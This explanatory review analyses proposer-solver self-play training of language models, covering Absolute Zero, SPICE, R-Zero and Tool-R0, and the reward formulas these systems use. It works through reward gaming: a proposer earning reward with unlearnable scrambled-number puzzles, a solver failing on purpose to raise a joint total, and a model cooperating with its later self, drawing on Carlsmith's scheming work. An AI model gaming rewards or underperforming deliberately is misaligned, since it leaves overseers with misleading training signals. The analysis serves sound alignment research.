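# When one language model writes the problems and solves them: does the proposer help the solver, exploit its weaknesses, or settle for an easy curriculum?

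## Background: one model in two roles

In proposer–solver self-play, a language model trains on problems it writes itself. The model invents a problem in its role as the proposer, then tries to solve that problem in its role as the solver. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns reward for problems that the solver gets right sometimes but not always. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built one such system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, on open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wanted to avoid relying on problems written by people because good ones are expensive and may run short, and because a model that surpassed humans might have little left to learn from the problems they can write.

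Both roles run on one network, so the proposer may have unusually good information about where the solver is weak. It could use that information to write problems that help the solver improve, or to collect reward without teaching the solver anything.

### Learning from checked answers

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every word or word-piece that might come next. A program draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the draws are random, the model can give different answers to the same question on different tries, called rollouts. If three of a model's eight rollouts on a problem are correct, its solve rate on that problem, written *p*, is 3/8.

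In reinforcement learning, each rollout receives a score, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the text of high-scoring rollouts more probable and the text of low-scoring ones less probable. The model needs no demonstration of how to reach the answer. The score often comes from a verifier, a program outside the model that can check an answer, such as a Python executor that runs code. The model learns little from a problem it always or never solves, because no rollout scores better than the rest.

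One network can play both roles because the prompt, which is the text the model continues, determines the role. The model acts as the solver when prompted with "Here is a function and an input; predict the output" and as the proposer when prompted with "Write a new function whose output is hard to predict". The two roles share all their weights, so training on the solver's rewards also changes the proposer, and vice versa.

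The proposer's prompts in Absolute Zero call for a puzzle for "a test subject" and describe it as an I.Q. test. They do not mention that the test subject is the same model or include how often the solver got earlier puzzles right. If the proposer comes to target the solver's weaknesses, its information about them must come from the model's weights, either because both roles draw on the same knowledge or because training on past rewards has changed the weights.

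### One step of the Absolute Zero Reasoner

The system works with small Python puzzles, each made of a program, an input and the resulting output. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one, the identity function, which returns its input. They note that the model could have started without it. The untrained model wrote the rest of the starting set.

A training step starts with the proposer. Its prompt contains six earlier puzzles, drawn at random from the stock, and an instruction to write something different. The model writes a program and one input, but not the answer. Python runs the program on the input, and the output becomes the answer key.

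The system also uses this run to check the proposal. It rejects the program if it crashes, returns nothing or uses a forbidden module, such as those for random numbers, the date and the operating system. Then Python runs the program a second time and compares the two outputs, because a program whose output varies has no fixed right answer. Two runs cannot prove that a program is deterministic, but Zhao and colleagues stopped at two to save computing time. Every puzzle that passes goes into the stock, whether or not it later earns the proposer any reward. A filter that decides which proposed problems may enter training is called a data gate, and this one checks only whether a puzzle is valid, not whether it is worth solving.

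The model then acts as the solver. It receives part of the puzzle and has to supply the missing part, which Python checks. The system estimates the solve rate from eight rollouts and uses it to compute the proposer's learnability reward. This reward is zero if all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, and otherwise increases with the number of failures. The solver receives a positive reward for a correct answer and a negative one for a wrong or badly formatted answer.

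Each step ends with an update to the model's weights. Three types of puzzle and two roles make six combinations, and each batch holds 64 samples of each combination. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for its own combination, so it never compares a proposer's reward directly with a solver's. Samples that scored above their combination's average become more probable. All six combinations update the same weights, so the next step begins with a slightly different proposer and solver. The published settings specify 500 such steps.

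The three types of puzzle differ in which part the solver has to supply. A made-up program can illustrate all of them:

```python
def f(xs):
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > total:
            total = total + x
    return total
```

For the input `[3, 2, 5]` the program returns 8, because the loop skips the 2.

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How Python marks it |
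|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input `[3, 2, 5]` | The output, 8 | Compares the answer with the recorded output |
| Abduction | The program and the output 8 | An input that produces 8 | Runs the program on the solver's input, so `[8]` and `[3, 5]` also pass |
| Induction | Some pairs, such as `[3, 2, 5]` → 8 and `[1, 1, 1]` → 1, and a short message | The program | Runs the solver's program on the inputs, including ones the solver has not seen |

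Deduction requires careful tracing, because a solver that simply adds up the list will wrongly answer 10. Abduction lends itself to trial and error, and the solver's answers grew longest on this type during training. For induction, the proposer instead receives an existing program from the stock and writes a set of inputs for it, with a message to guide the solver. The message is necessary because infinitely many programs fit any finite list of input-output pairs. The system holds back half of the pairs so a solver cannot pass with a program that merely looks up the examples it has seen.

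### What the training achieved

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on nine outside benchmarks, three of coding and six of mathematics. In their main result, the overall average of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an open programming model with about seven billion weights, rose from 40.2 to 50.4 with no outside training problems except the one-line seed. The best comparison model of similar size, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems, scored 48.6. *Absolute Zero* appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025.

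Most of the gain came from mathematics, although the model had practised only on Python puzzles. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, and its coding average from 56.6 to 61.6. Gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter coder model to 10.2 for the 7-billion one and 13.2 for the 14-billion one. They also depended on the model family. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from ordinary training on curated mathematics problems.

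Several of these scores come from small tests. The AIME 2024 mathematics competition has thirty problems, so the coder model's rise there from 6.7 to 20.0 per cent means four more correct answers. The starting scores are also low, because these base models have had little training in answering questions. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8 to 46.8 under self-play, while the version that Qwen's developers had tuned to follow instructions scored 46.7 on the same tests. Some of the improvement may therefore be ability that the model already had and that other kinds of further training would also have brought out.

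The variety of puzzles helped. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general-purpose model on deduction alone, it scored 43.3 instead of 46.8. They also tested whether training the proposer helps more than using an untrained one, and found a modest effect.

### When no program can mark the answer

Every problem in Absolute Zero is a program, so Python can produce the answer key. An algebra word problem can't be run this way. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) addresses such problems, again using one set of weights for both roles. The system starts from a single prompt that names a topic, such as word problems with linear equations, and contains no example problems.

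Chen and colleagues have the proposer write only the question, because both roles come from the same model and there is no reason to trust the proposer's answer over the solver's. The solver tries each problem four times, and its most frequent answer, the majority-vote label, counts as correct. Attempts that match this label earn 1 and the others earn 0. The proposer earns 1 unless all four answers agree, which suggests that the problem is too easy, or all four differ, which suggests that it is too hard.

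A majority-vote label measures agreement, so it can be wrong when most of the solver's attempts make the same mistake. In one of the paper's samples, from step 20 of the arithmetic run, the proposer generated 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculated the division as roughly 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most of the four attempts drop the fraction in the same way, 235 becomes the label, and training then reinforces the mistake and penalises any rollout with the correct answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nothing inside the loop can correct the model's consistent errors.

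Shared weights make this worse, because the question, the attempts and the label all come from the same model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks training signals by reliability. It puts proof checkers first, the results of running code second, and a model's agreement with itself in the bottom group. By that ranking, Absolute Zero's training signal is much more reliable than majority voting.

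For programming problems, Chen and colleagues used a method between the two. The proposer writes a problem and five tests, each with an input and an expected output. A computer runs the solver's program on the tests, and the solver's reward is the fraction it passes. The proposer can get an expected output wrong, in which case a correct program fails that test. In Absolute Zero, Python computes the expected outputs instead.

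The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and its coding variant for the programming test. Chen and colleagues also ran a version that rewarded the solver only for putting its answer in the requested form, to find out how much of any gain came from better formatting alone.

| Test | Before training | Reward for format only | Full self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication (4,096 problems) | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
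| Linear equations (100 problems) | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |
| Codeforces programming (123 problems) | 32.0% | not applicable | 39.1% |

Formatting explains little of the improvement on multiplication but most of it on linear equations, where 11.3 of the 16 points came without any reward for the answer itself. The scores are also somewhat inflated, since they average the best test-set score that each of three runs reached within 100 steps. The multiplication result still looks solid, and it suggests that a majority vote works well enough when the model is already right most of the time, as it was here (79 per cent).

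The proposer's first arithmetic sample was 563 + 247 − 189, and by step 20 it was combining division, brackets and powers. Chen and colleagues compared problems written during training with a fixed set of 6,400 that the model had written in advance, under instructions to vary the difficulty. The fixed set was less diverse, and the solver learned less from it. This supports writing problems during training, but not necessarily training the proposer. With a frozen proposer, which receives prompts but no training, the solver still reached 93.4, 56.3 and 34.3 per cent on the three tests.

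### Earlier work, and what the large developers disclose

Both systems descend from asymmetric self-play, which *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced for agents in mazes and simple simulations. One agent, Alice, performs actions, such as opening a door and switching off a light, and a second agent, Bob, must then undo or repeat them. Alice's reward increases with the time Bob takes and decreases with the time Alice takes, so Alice's best strategy is to find the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI's robotics team, applied the idea to a simulated robot arm. Alice arranged objects and earned reward when Bob failed to reproduce the arrangement. Because Alice had already produced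 it, every goal was achievable, and Bob could learn by imitating Alice's movements. Without imitation, Bob failed all the test tasks. In both projects Alice and Bob had separate weights, and Alice could learn Bob's weak points only from which tasks earned reward.

The robot-arm work is a public example of a leading developer training a system on goals that another part of the system proposed, but it did not involve a language model. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such companies now train their largest language models on problems the models propose. Chen, Wang and Qu point out that outsiders see only what frontier laboratories choose to publish, and that this hides the most advanced work in particular. The detailed experiments on proposers and solvers with shared weights mostly use open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and their results may not carry over to much larger ones.

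### Help, exploit or settle

A proposer rewarded for the solver's partial failures could develop in three directions, and a single training run might go through more than one.

The proposer may help the solver by writing problems slightly harder than those it can reliably solve, where practice also improves its performance on problems from other sources. If so, the solver's scores on outside tests would keep rising, and would rise further than with a frozen proposer. A saved early copy of the solver would do steadily worse on each new batch of problems, while the current solver would still get a fair share of them right.

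The proposer may exploit the solver's weaknesses. A good teacher also looks for weaknesses, so targeting them counts as exploitation only if the solver doesn't improve. For example, the proposer might discover that tedious bookkeeping or ambiguous questions make the solver fail about half the time, however much it practises. Proposer rewards would then be high and the same trick would recur across problems, but the solver would make no progress on outside tests. Zhao and colleagues report a passage from the Llama run that sounds like exploitation, in which the proposer wrote that it aimed to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". But the prompt had asked for a puzzle that was hard to predict, and a single passage is weak evidence about what the reward had taught the model.

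The two roles may also settle for an easy curriculum. Both rewards train the same weights, so training could drift towards a familiar kind of problem that the solver gets right often enough to earn its reward and wrong often enough for the proposer to earn one too. Both rewards would hold steady while the problems grew more alike. An outside model of fixed ability would do no worse on the new problems than on the old, and the solver's scores on outside tests would level off. In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues saw some tension between the roles, with one role's reward often falling as the other's rose, and their measures of the programs' complexity and variety went up during training. These results count against settling in those runs, but they don't rule out exploitation, because a proposer that had learned to confuse the solver would also write longer and more tangled programs.

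## What learnability rewards pay for

Whether a proposer helps the solver, exploits its weaknesses or settles for an easy curriculum depends first on which problems earn it the most reward. Absolute Zero and several later systems compute the proposer's reward from the solve rate. Their stated aims are similar, to favor problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, but their formulas reward quite different problems.

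### Four reward rules

Absolute Zero's reward is zero when all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed. Otherwise it is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The reward is therefore highest, at 7/8, when one attempt succeeds, and falls to 1/8 when seven do.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains separate copies of one model as proposer and solver, on mathematics problems without a verifier. The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of the solver's ten attempts that match the majority-vote label. The reward peaks at 1 when *p* is 50 per cent and falls linearly to 0 when *p* is 0 or 100 per cent. Because *p* measures agreement with the majority, ten identical wrong answers count as fully solved. The proposer also loses reward for problems that resemble others in the same batch.

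*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weights for the proposer and the solver. The proposer writes questions from a document that the solver can't see, and takes the correct answer from that document. The proposer's reward is exp(−(*v* − 0.25)² / 0.02), where *v* = *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of the solver's marks and *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. The reward peaks at 1 when half the attempts succeed, where *v* reaches its maximum of 0.25, and falls to about 0.04 when all or none succeed.

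*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trains models to use software tools, which means choosing a function from a list and filling in its arguments. The proposer receives the full difficulty reward of 1 for any problem with a solve rate between 25 and 75 per cent. Outside that band the reward is exp(−*d*² / (2 × 0.12²)), where *d* is the distance to the nearer edge, and it is zero if none of eight attempts matches the proposer's answer. The constant reward within the band allows for noise, since a problem with a true solve rate of 50 per cent produces two to six successes in eight attempts 93 per cent of the time, and finer distinctions would mostly reward luck.

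| Reward at a measured solve rate of | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| R-Zero (before the repetition penalty) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| SPICE | 0.28 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Tool-R0 (difficulty reward only) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

Tool-R0 gives zero reward at a success rate of 0.1 because its formula cuts off rewards below 0.125, the lowest non-zero rate possible with eight attempts. Without the cut-off, the smooth curve would give a reward of 0.46.

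The rules differ most on hard problems. A problem that the solver gets right one time in ten receives nearly the maximum reward under Absolute Zero's rule and little or nothing under the others. Absolute Zero's reward is 0.5 at a solve rate of one half and keeps rising as problems get harder. *GeoX* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which applies this rule to questions about satellite images, incorrectly describes the reward as peaking at one half.

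GeoX also gives the solver partial credit for near misses on numerical answers, which weakens the protection against impossible problems. If the right count is 10 and the solver answers 1 on every attempt, each attempt scores 0.1. Because the average is above zero, the proposer gets a reward of 0.9 for a problem the solver never got right.

### What Absolute Zero's rule favours in practice

With only eight attempts, the solver will usually fail a very hard problem every time, and the proposer will earn nothing for it. Zhao and colleagues don't calculate the resulting average reward, but it can be derived from their rule with a short calculation.

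Let *p* be the true solve rate and *n* the number of independent attempts. If the rule had no exceptions, the average reward would be 1 − *p*. The exception for problems that the solver always gets right changes nothing, since 1 − *p* is already zero there. The exception for total failure takes away a reward of 1, and total failure happens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The expected reward is therefore

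(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With eight attempts this peaks at a solve rate of about 0.26, where the proposer earns 0.65 on average. The best-paid solve rate moves towards zero as the number of attempts grows:

| Attempts per problem | Best-paid solve rate | Expected reward there |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

With two attempts, the formula simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Each further attempt makes the measurement more precise, but it also shifts the highest reward to harder problems. Raising the number of attempts to reduce noise therefore also changes the curriculum.

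With eight attempts per problem, the proposer's average reward is 0.47 for a problem with a true solve rate of 0.1, almost as high as the 0.50 for one with a solve rate of 0.5. The reward for the harder problem varies more, and is zero 43 per cent of the time and 7/8 another 38 per cent of the time.

A preference for hard problems probably does more harm when the answer key is unreliable. In Absolute Zero, Python computes the key, so a low solve rate means the solver finds the puzzle hard. Without a verifier, the key may be wrong. Huang and colleagues point out that very low agreement among the solver's answers often means that the question is ambiguous or badly posed, or that its key is unreliable. They keep a problem only if three to seven of the solver's ten attempts match the majority answer.

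### Does the shape of the reward matter?

Liu and colleagues compared four proposer rewards in SPICE, starting from the open model Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 35.8 on eleven tests before training. The average rose to 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward, 41.4 with a flat reward for any problem with both successful and failed attempts, 43.6 with R-Zero's reward, and 44.9 with SPICE's own.

The first three totals don't quite match the mathematics and general-reasoning averages that Liu and colleagues report beside them. Weighting those averages by the number of tests reproduces SPICE's 44.9 but gives 41.9, 42.4 and 44.1 for the other rules. The order stays the same, but SPICE's lead over Absolute Zero's rule shrinks from 4.2 points to 3.0. The setting may also favour a reward that peaks at intermediate solve rates, because a proposer that misreads its document produces a wrong answer key, and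 questions with wrong keys tend to have low solve rates.

Acikgoz and colleagues tested their difficulty reward by removing it, and the average score of their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fell from 47.8 to 43.5. When they kept the reward but replaced its smooth edges with sharp ones, so that a problem just outside the band earned nothing, the average was 44.1, so nearly all of the benefit was lost. Their explanation is that with smooth edges, the proposer can still learn which way to adjust a problem that is slightly too easy or too hard. Absolute Zero's reward also has a sharp edge, since it falls from 7/8 for one success to 0 for none.

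Both experiments suggest that calibrating difficulty helps the solver, at least in these systems. They leave open what kind of difficulty the proposer supplies.

### Solve rate and learning progress

Zhao and colleagues define the learnability reward, in their general framework, as the model's expected improvement after training on a problem, but the system they built computes it from the solve rate, which is a different quantity. Learning progress is how much the solver improves on other problems after training on this one. Measuring it directly means testing the solver, training it and testing it again. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) recount in *No Regrets* that early automatic curricula did select tasks this way. Estimating a solve rate takes much less compute because it requires only a few attempts and no training.

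A problem's solve rate roughly indicates how strongly training on it will change the solver's weights, because training relies on differences between attempts, and scores differ most when half the attempts succeed. Whether that change helps with anything else depends on why the solver fails, and a solve rate of 50 per cent can have at least five causes.

| Why half the attempts fail | Example | What practice could improve |
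|---|---|---|
| The solver has half learned a skill | It sometimes traces a loop inside another loop correctly and sometimes loses its place | The skill, wherever else it is useful |
| The question is ambiguous | "How many days are there from Monday to Friday?", with attempts split between 4 and 5 | Guessing which reading the answer key follows |
| The answer is unpredictable | Whether a thoroughly scrambled number is odd or even | Only recall of this one answer |
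| The problem has needless bulk | 69 easy steps, each of which the solver gets right 99 per cent of the time | Care over long calculations, at a high cost |
| The model has an accidental quirk | It misreads one unusual name, but solves the same problem with another name | That one quirk |

Only the half-learned skill is clearly worth training on. The value of problems that are difficult only because of their length is harder to judge. If practice halves the error rate per step, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the solver's success on the 69-step problem rises from 50 to 71 per cent, and the improved accuracy might carry over to other long calculations. But the proposer can then double the number of steps, which brings the solve rate back to 50 per cent. It could keep earning rewards this way without ever introducing a new idea.

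### A puzzle that stays at 50 per cent

Unpredictable answers make the clearest test case, because practice on one such puzzle gives the solver no help with the next. Consider this made-up program:

```python
def f(x):
    for _ in range(1000):
        x = (x * x + 12345) % 1000003
    return x % 2
```

The program takes a whole number, squares it, adds 12,345 and keeps the remainder after division by 1,000,003. After a thousand rounds, it returns 0 if the result is even and 1 if it is odd. Python runs it almost instantly and gets the same output every time. A language model would have to carry numbers of up to six digits through all thousand rounds without an error. Absolute Zero limits each answer to 8,096 tokens (words or word-pieces), or about eight per round. There is no obvious shortcut, so the solver can only guess.

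If the solver's guesses split evenly between 0 and 1, half of them will be right. With eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward under Absolute Zero's rule is 0.5 − 0.5⁸, or about 0.496. The proposer can make a new puzzle by changing the input or a constant, and the solver will do no better on it than on the last one. The proposer can therefore keep earning this reward indefinitely while the solver learns nothing.

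Absolute Zero's published checks would let the program into the stock of valid puzzles. The forbidden modules include `hashlib` and `bcrypt`, which offer ready-made ways to scramble data, but this program imports no modules and scrambles data with ordinary arithmetic. It would pass the other checks too.

The other rules would give it an even larger share of their maximum reward. With each system's number of attempts, the same even guessing earns an average of about 0.75 under R-Zero's formula, 0.91 under SPICE's and 0.97 under Tool-R0's, all close to the highest expected reward possible for any problem. It would also pass R-Zero's data gate 89 per cent of the time. Absolute Zero's reward peaks at a different success rate, but a small change to the program gets close to that peak. If the last line returns `x % 4` instead, there are four possible outputs, so a random guess succeeds a quarter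 of the time and the expected reward is 0.65, almost exactly the maximum.

The solver may even get slightly worse. Some of its guesses will be right by luck, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to them, even though it was no better than the reasoning in the wrong attempts.

The scheme works only if the solver's guesses vary. A solver that always answers 0 when it can't work out the result will produce eight identical answers, and Absolute Zero's rule then gives the proposer no reward. Training also compares each of the proposer's rewards with the average for that type of task, so a reward of 0.496 encourages more such puzzles only while that average is lower. On the other hand, a proposal that fails the validity checks scores −1, which favours any short template that reliably runs. This reasoning covers only incentives, and it would take experiments to show whether trained proposers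 actually find such puzzles.

### What research on automatic curricula found

Before Absolute Zero, researchers had used *p*(1 − *p*) to choose tasks for reinforcement learning agents in mazes and simulations. This formula began as a simplification of a more careful measure, *p*(*p*\* − *p*), which Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Here *p*\* is the best success rate the agent could ever reach on the task.

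They derived this measure for very simple agents. In one case, the agent chooses between two actions, one of which reaches the goal with a fixed probability while the other never does. They proved that the expected improvement from one training step is 2*ηp*(1 − *p*/*p*\*), where the learning rate *η* sets the size of each step. If the agent can eventually master the task, *p*\* is 1 and the improvement is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). If success is partly luck and the agent already picks the right action every time, *p* equals *p*\* and the expected improvement is zero.

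The scrambled-number puzzle is like the second case. Across a stream of such puzzles with fresh numbers, the solver's solve rate is already 0.5, the best it can reach. The original measure therefore gives zero, while *p*(1 − *p*) gives its maximum. However, *p*\* is much harder to estimate than *p*, because eight attempts show how often the solver succeeds now, but not how often it could succeed after more training.

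The proof also assumes that training on one task does not affect any other. It therefore covers only improvement on the practised task, but a proposer that teaches well must improve the solver on problems it has not practised.

Huang and colleagues' theoretical argument for aiming at 50 per cent has a similar gap. They cite a result that the KL divergence between the current solver and an optimal one, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at least *p*(1 − *p*)/(2*β*²), where *p* is the solve rate and *β* is a setting of the training objective. This bound is largest when *p* is one half, so problems at that solve rate leave the solver far from optimal. But on a scrambled-number puzzle, the solver could close that distance by memorising a single digit.

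Rutherford and colleagues provide the best experimental support for *p*(1 − *p*). They give three reasons for using it. The first is that *p* is the chance of a success to learn from and 1 − *p* is the room for improvement, so their product estimates the expected gain. This assumes that the agent can eventually succeed every time. The second is the derivation by Tzannetos and colleagues, and the third is that *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome.

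Their method tests the current agent on random levels, such as mazes or rooms for a simulated robot to cross. By default, it tests 5,000 levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest *p*(1 − *p*) and draws half of the training levels from those. In four test environments, it produced more robust agents than leading rival methods did. In the single-robot tests, all the methods did about equally well on average across random levels, and the advantage appeared on the levels where each agent was weakest. The rival methods tried to select levels by regret, the gap between the agent's performance and the best possible, but they estimated it poorly, so they spent much of their training on levels the agent had already mastered.

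Rutherford and colleagues also tried 1 − *p*, which is Absolute Zero's formula without the rule that gives zero reward when every attempt fails. It matched *p*(1 − *p*) in the single-robot tests when they restricted it to levels that had a solution. Without that restriction it did poorly, because it scored impossible levels highest. Absolute Zero's rule gives some protection against this, but a problem with a true solve rate of only 2 per cent still has about a 15 per cent chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts and earning a reward.

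Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks with a yes-or-no outcome, but the scrambled-number program meets both conditions. Their mazes are safer mainly because a random generator produces them without regard to the score. Tzannetos and colleagues likewise choose from a fixed pool of tasks. Tasks that an agent can only guess at are probably rare in such collections. But training a proposer on the score makes whatever earns a high score more common, including kinds of problem that a random generator would hardly ever produce.

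## Do the two roles have a reason to cooperate?

The same network is trained on both rewards, so the two roles may have a reason to cooperate, even though the proposer earns more when the solver fails some of the time. Two of the systems described so far, Absolute Zero and SPICE, define their training goal as a single total of both rewards. A model that maximised this total might do best if the solver usually succeeded and the proposer still earned its reward. Whether training pushes the model towards this outcome depends on which reward is applied to each piece of text it writes.

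### What the written objectives reward

Zhao and colleagues define the goal of Absolute Zero as the proposer's reward plus λ times the solver's average reward. The coefficient λ is zero or larger and sets how much solving counts relative to proposing. For a problem that the solver gets right sometimes but not always, the proposer earns 1 − *p* and the solver averages *p*, so the total is

(1 − *p*) + λ*p* = 1 − (1 − λ)*p*

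The papers don't include this calculation or the similar ones below, which simply apply their formulas.

If λ is less than 1, the total falls as the solver improves, so maximising it would favour failing more often. If λ is exactly 1, the proposer loses whatever the solver gains, so the total is 1 at every solve rate above zero, even on problems the solver always gets right. Maximising the total then means avoiding problems on which every attempt fails, but beyond that a better solver adds nothing to it.

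The scores that Absolute Zero uses in practice differ slightly from this objective. A wrong but well-formatted answer scores −0.5 instead of 0, so the solver's average is 1.5*p* − 0.5. With λ at 1, the total would not depend on *p* without this penalty. With it, the total becomes 0.5 + 0.5*p*, which is highest when the problems are so trivial that the solver gets everything right.

The result is different when the proposer's reward peaks at intermediate difficulty. For example, the reward 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the solve rate, is 1 at *p* = ½ and 0 at either extreme. Adding the solver's weighted reward, λ*p*, moves the peak of the total to *p* = ½ + λ/8, for any λ up to 4. At λ = 1, the best solve rate is 62.5 per cent instead of 50, so the joint objective still favours problems that challenge the solver, but somewhat easier ones than the proposer's reward alone would favour.

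SPICE also rewards the proposer most when the solver gets half of its answers to a question right. The solver answers each question eight times and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Liu and colleagues write the objective as the sum of the two roles' rewards.

| Correct answers out of eight | Proposer's reward | Solver's average reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
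| 7 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Taken literally, this objective rewards a capable solver for deliberately getting some answers wrong. If the solver could answer a question correctly all eight times, getting three answers wrong would raise the total from 1.04 to 1.61.

### Why failing doesn't pay the solver

Both systems train the model with policy-gradient methods, which make a sampled piece of text more or less probable according to the reward credited to it. They credit each role's text with only that role's reward, not the total for both roles.

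SPICE shows this most clearly because it uses the same eight answers to set the proposer's reward and to train the solver. If five are right and three are wrong, the proposer earns 0.99. The solver's average score is 0.625, so training makes each right answer (0.375 above average) more probable and each wrong answer (0.625 below average) less probable, even though the wrong answers helped the proposer earn its reward.

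Absolute Zero also keeps the two roles' rewards separate by computing an average for each role and puzzle type. The update subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the spread of rewards within the group. The coefficient λ doesn't appear in the update.

An algorithm that maximised the total as written would have to credit the proposer's text with the solver's successes, and the solver's answers with their effect on the proposer's reward. Under Absolute Zero's formula with λ below 1, the credit for affecting the proposer's reward would outweigh the solver's own reward and train the solver to fail. Both systems leave out this credit across roles, so the solver earns nothing for failures that raise the proposer's reward, and the proposer earns nothing for a problem merely because the solver often succeeds on it.

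The two roles still share weights, so an update for one changes the other, and the proposer chooses much of the data used to train both. In Absolute Zero, a proposal can affect both roles' rewards many steps later, because valid puzzles are stored and may be reused as examples in later proposer prompts or to fill a batch with too few valid new puzzles. None of those later rewards are credited to the original proposal.

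### Can training teach a model to help its later self?

Training over many steps may not favour helpful proposals, even if they lead to higher rewards later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether training favours this kind of behaviour in very simple agents, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden when some behaviour would raise performance but the learning algorithm doesn't train the system to do it. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when a learning system changes the distribution of its own future inputs, as a proposer does when it adds puzzles to the stock.

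One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to its reward in the current round and subtracts a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The training algorithm counts only the current round's reward, so cooperation would show that the agent had learned to benefit its later self anyway.

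With a plain policy-gradient method, agents almost never learned to cooperate. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why in *Scheming AIs* (2023). An agent earns more in the current round by defecting, whether it starts in a good position, thanks to earlier cooperation, or a bad one. The update compares only actions within that round, so it doesn't reinforce the earlier cooperation.

Carlsmith calls his understanding hazy and raises a possible exception. If past cooperation has put an agent in a good position, the agent gets more reward than expected whatever it does now, and perhaps this surplus reinforces cooperation. For a policy-gradient agent with a fixed policy, the surplus should cancel out on average, because it doesn't depend on what the agent does in the current round. But whether it cancels out depends on the algorithm, and Krueger and colleagues found that cooperation did emerge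 under two kinds of training.

In population-based training, several agents learn in parallel, and the algorithm regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of agents from the best-performing fifth. It therefore selects whole agents instead of single actions. Large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when the replacements were frequent, partly because selection can depend on rewards over several rounds. But cooperation also emerged when selection followed every round. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it tends to be in a good position when the algorithm compares agents.

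The same correlation can affect Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. Even when the algorithm ignored all future rewards, three of five runs settled at 80 to 90 per cent cooperation. Cooperative moves had mostly followed other cooperative moves, so their average reward was misleadingly high. Agents with only a single-number policy or a pair of reward estimates produced this pattern without any model of a partner or concept of a deal.

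Absolute Zero and SPICE resemble the plain policy-gradient case, which suggests that their updates don't favour sacrifices by one role for the other. But the evidence comes from agents much simpler than language models. Researchers also slowly select between whole models by trying different settings and keeping the training runs they like best. Carlsmith considers this pressure weak compared with the updates. It would favour comfortable cooperation if the researchers chose runs by total reward, but probably not if they chose them by scores on outside tests.

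### Could a model favour itself on purpose?

A model could also have a reason to cooperate before training starts, instead of learning one from the rewards. If the proposer recognises the solver as itself and wants the solver to earn reward too, it could choose, among problems that earn the proposer equal reward, the ones that suit the solver best. The solver might then help the proposer in return. Each step in this argument is open to doubt.

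The first obstacle to cooperation is that the proposer may not recognize the solver as itself. Absolute Zero's prompts describe the solver only as a test subject. A capable model might infer that it is writing problems for itself, since descriptions of self-play are public, but training gives it no reason to do so. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds, and it would be the same if the solver were a different model with the same success rate.

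The proposer must also care about reward, including reward earned outside its own turn. On its alignment blog, OpenAI defines reward-seeking as a model representing its grader and acting on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can respond to training without seeking reward, by acquiring habits that earned reward, as the agents in the prisoner's dilemma did. The research agenda *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), from the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that current models which do seek reward probably want the grader's approval for its own sake, not as a means to a later goal. But it adds that existing measurements are consistent with either motive.

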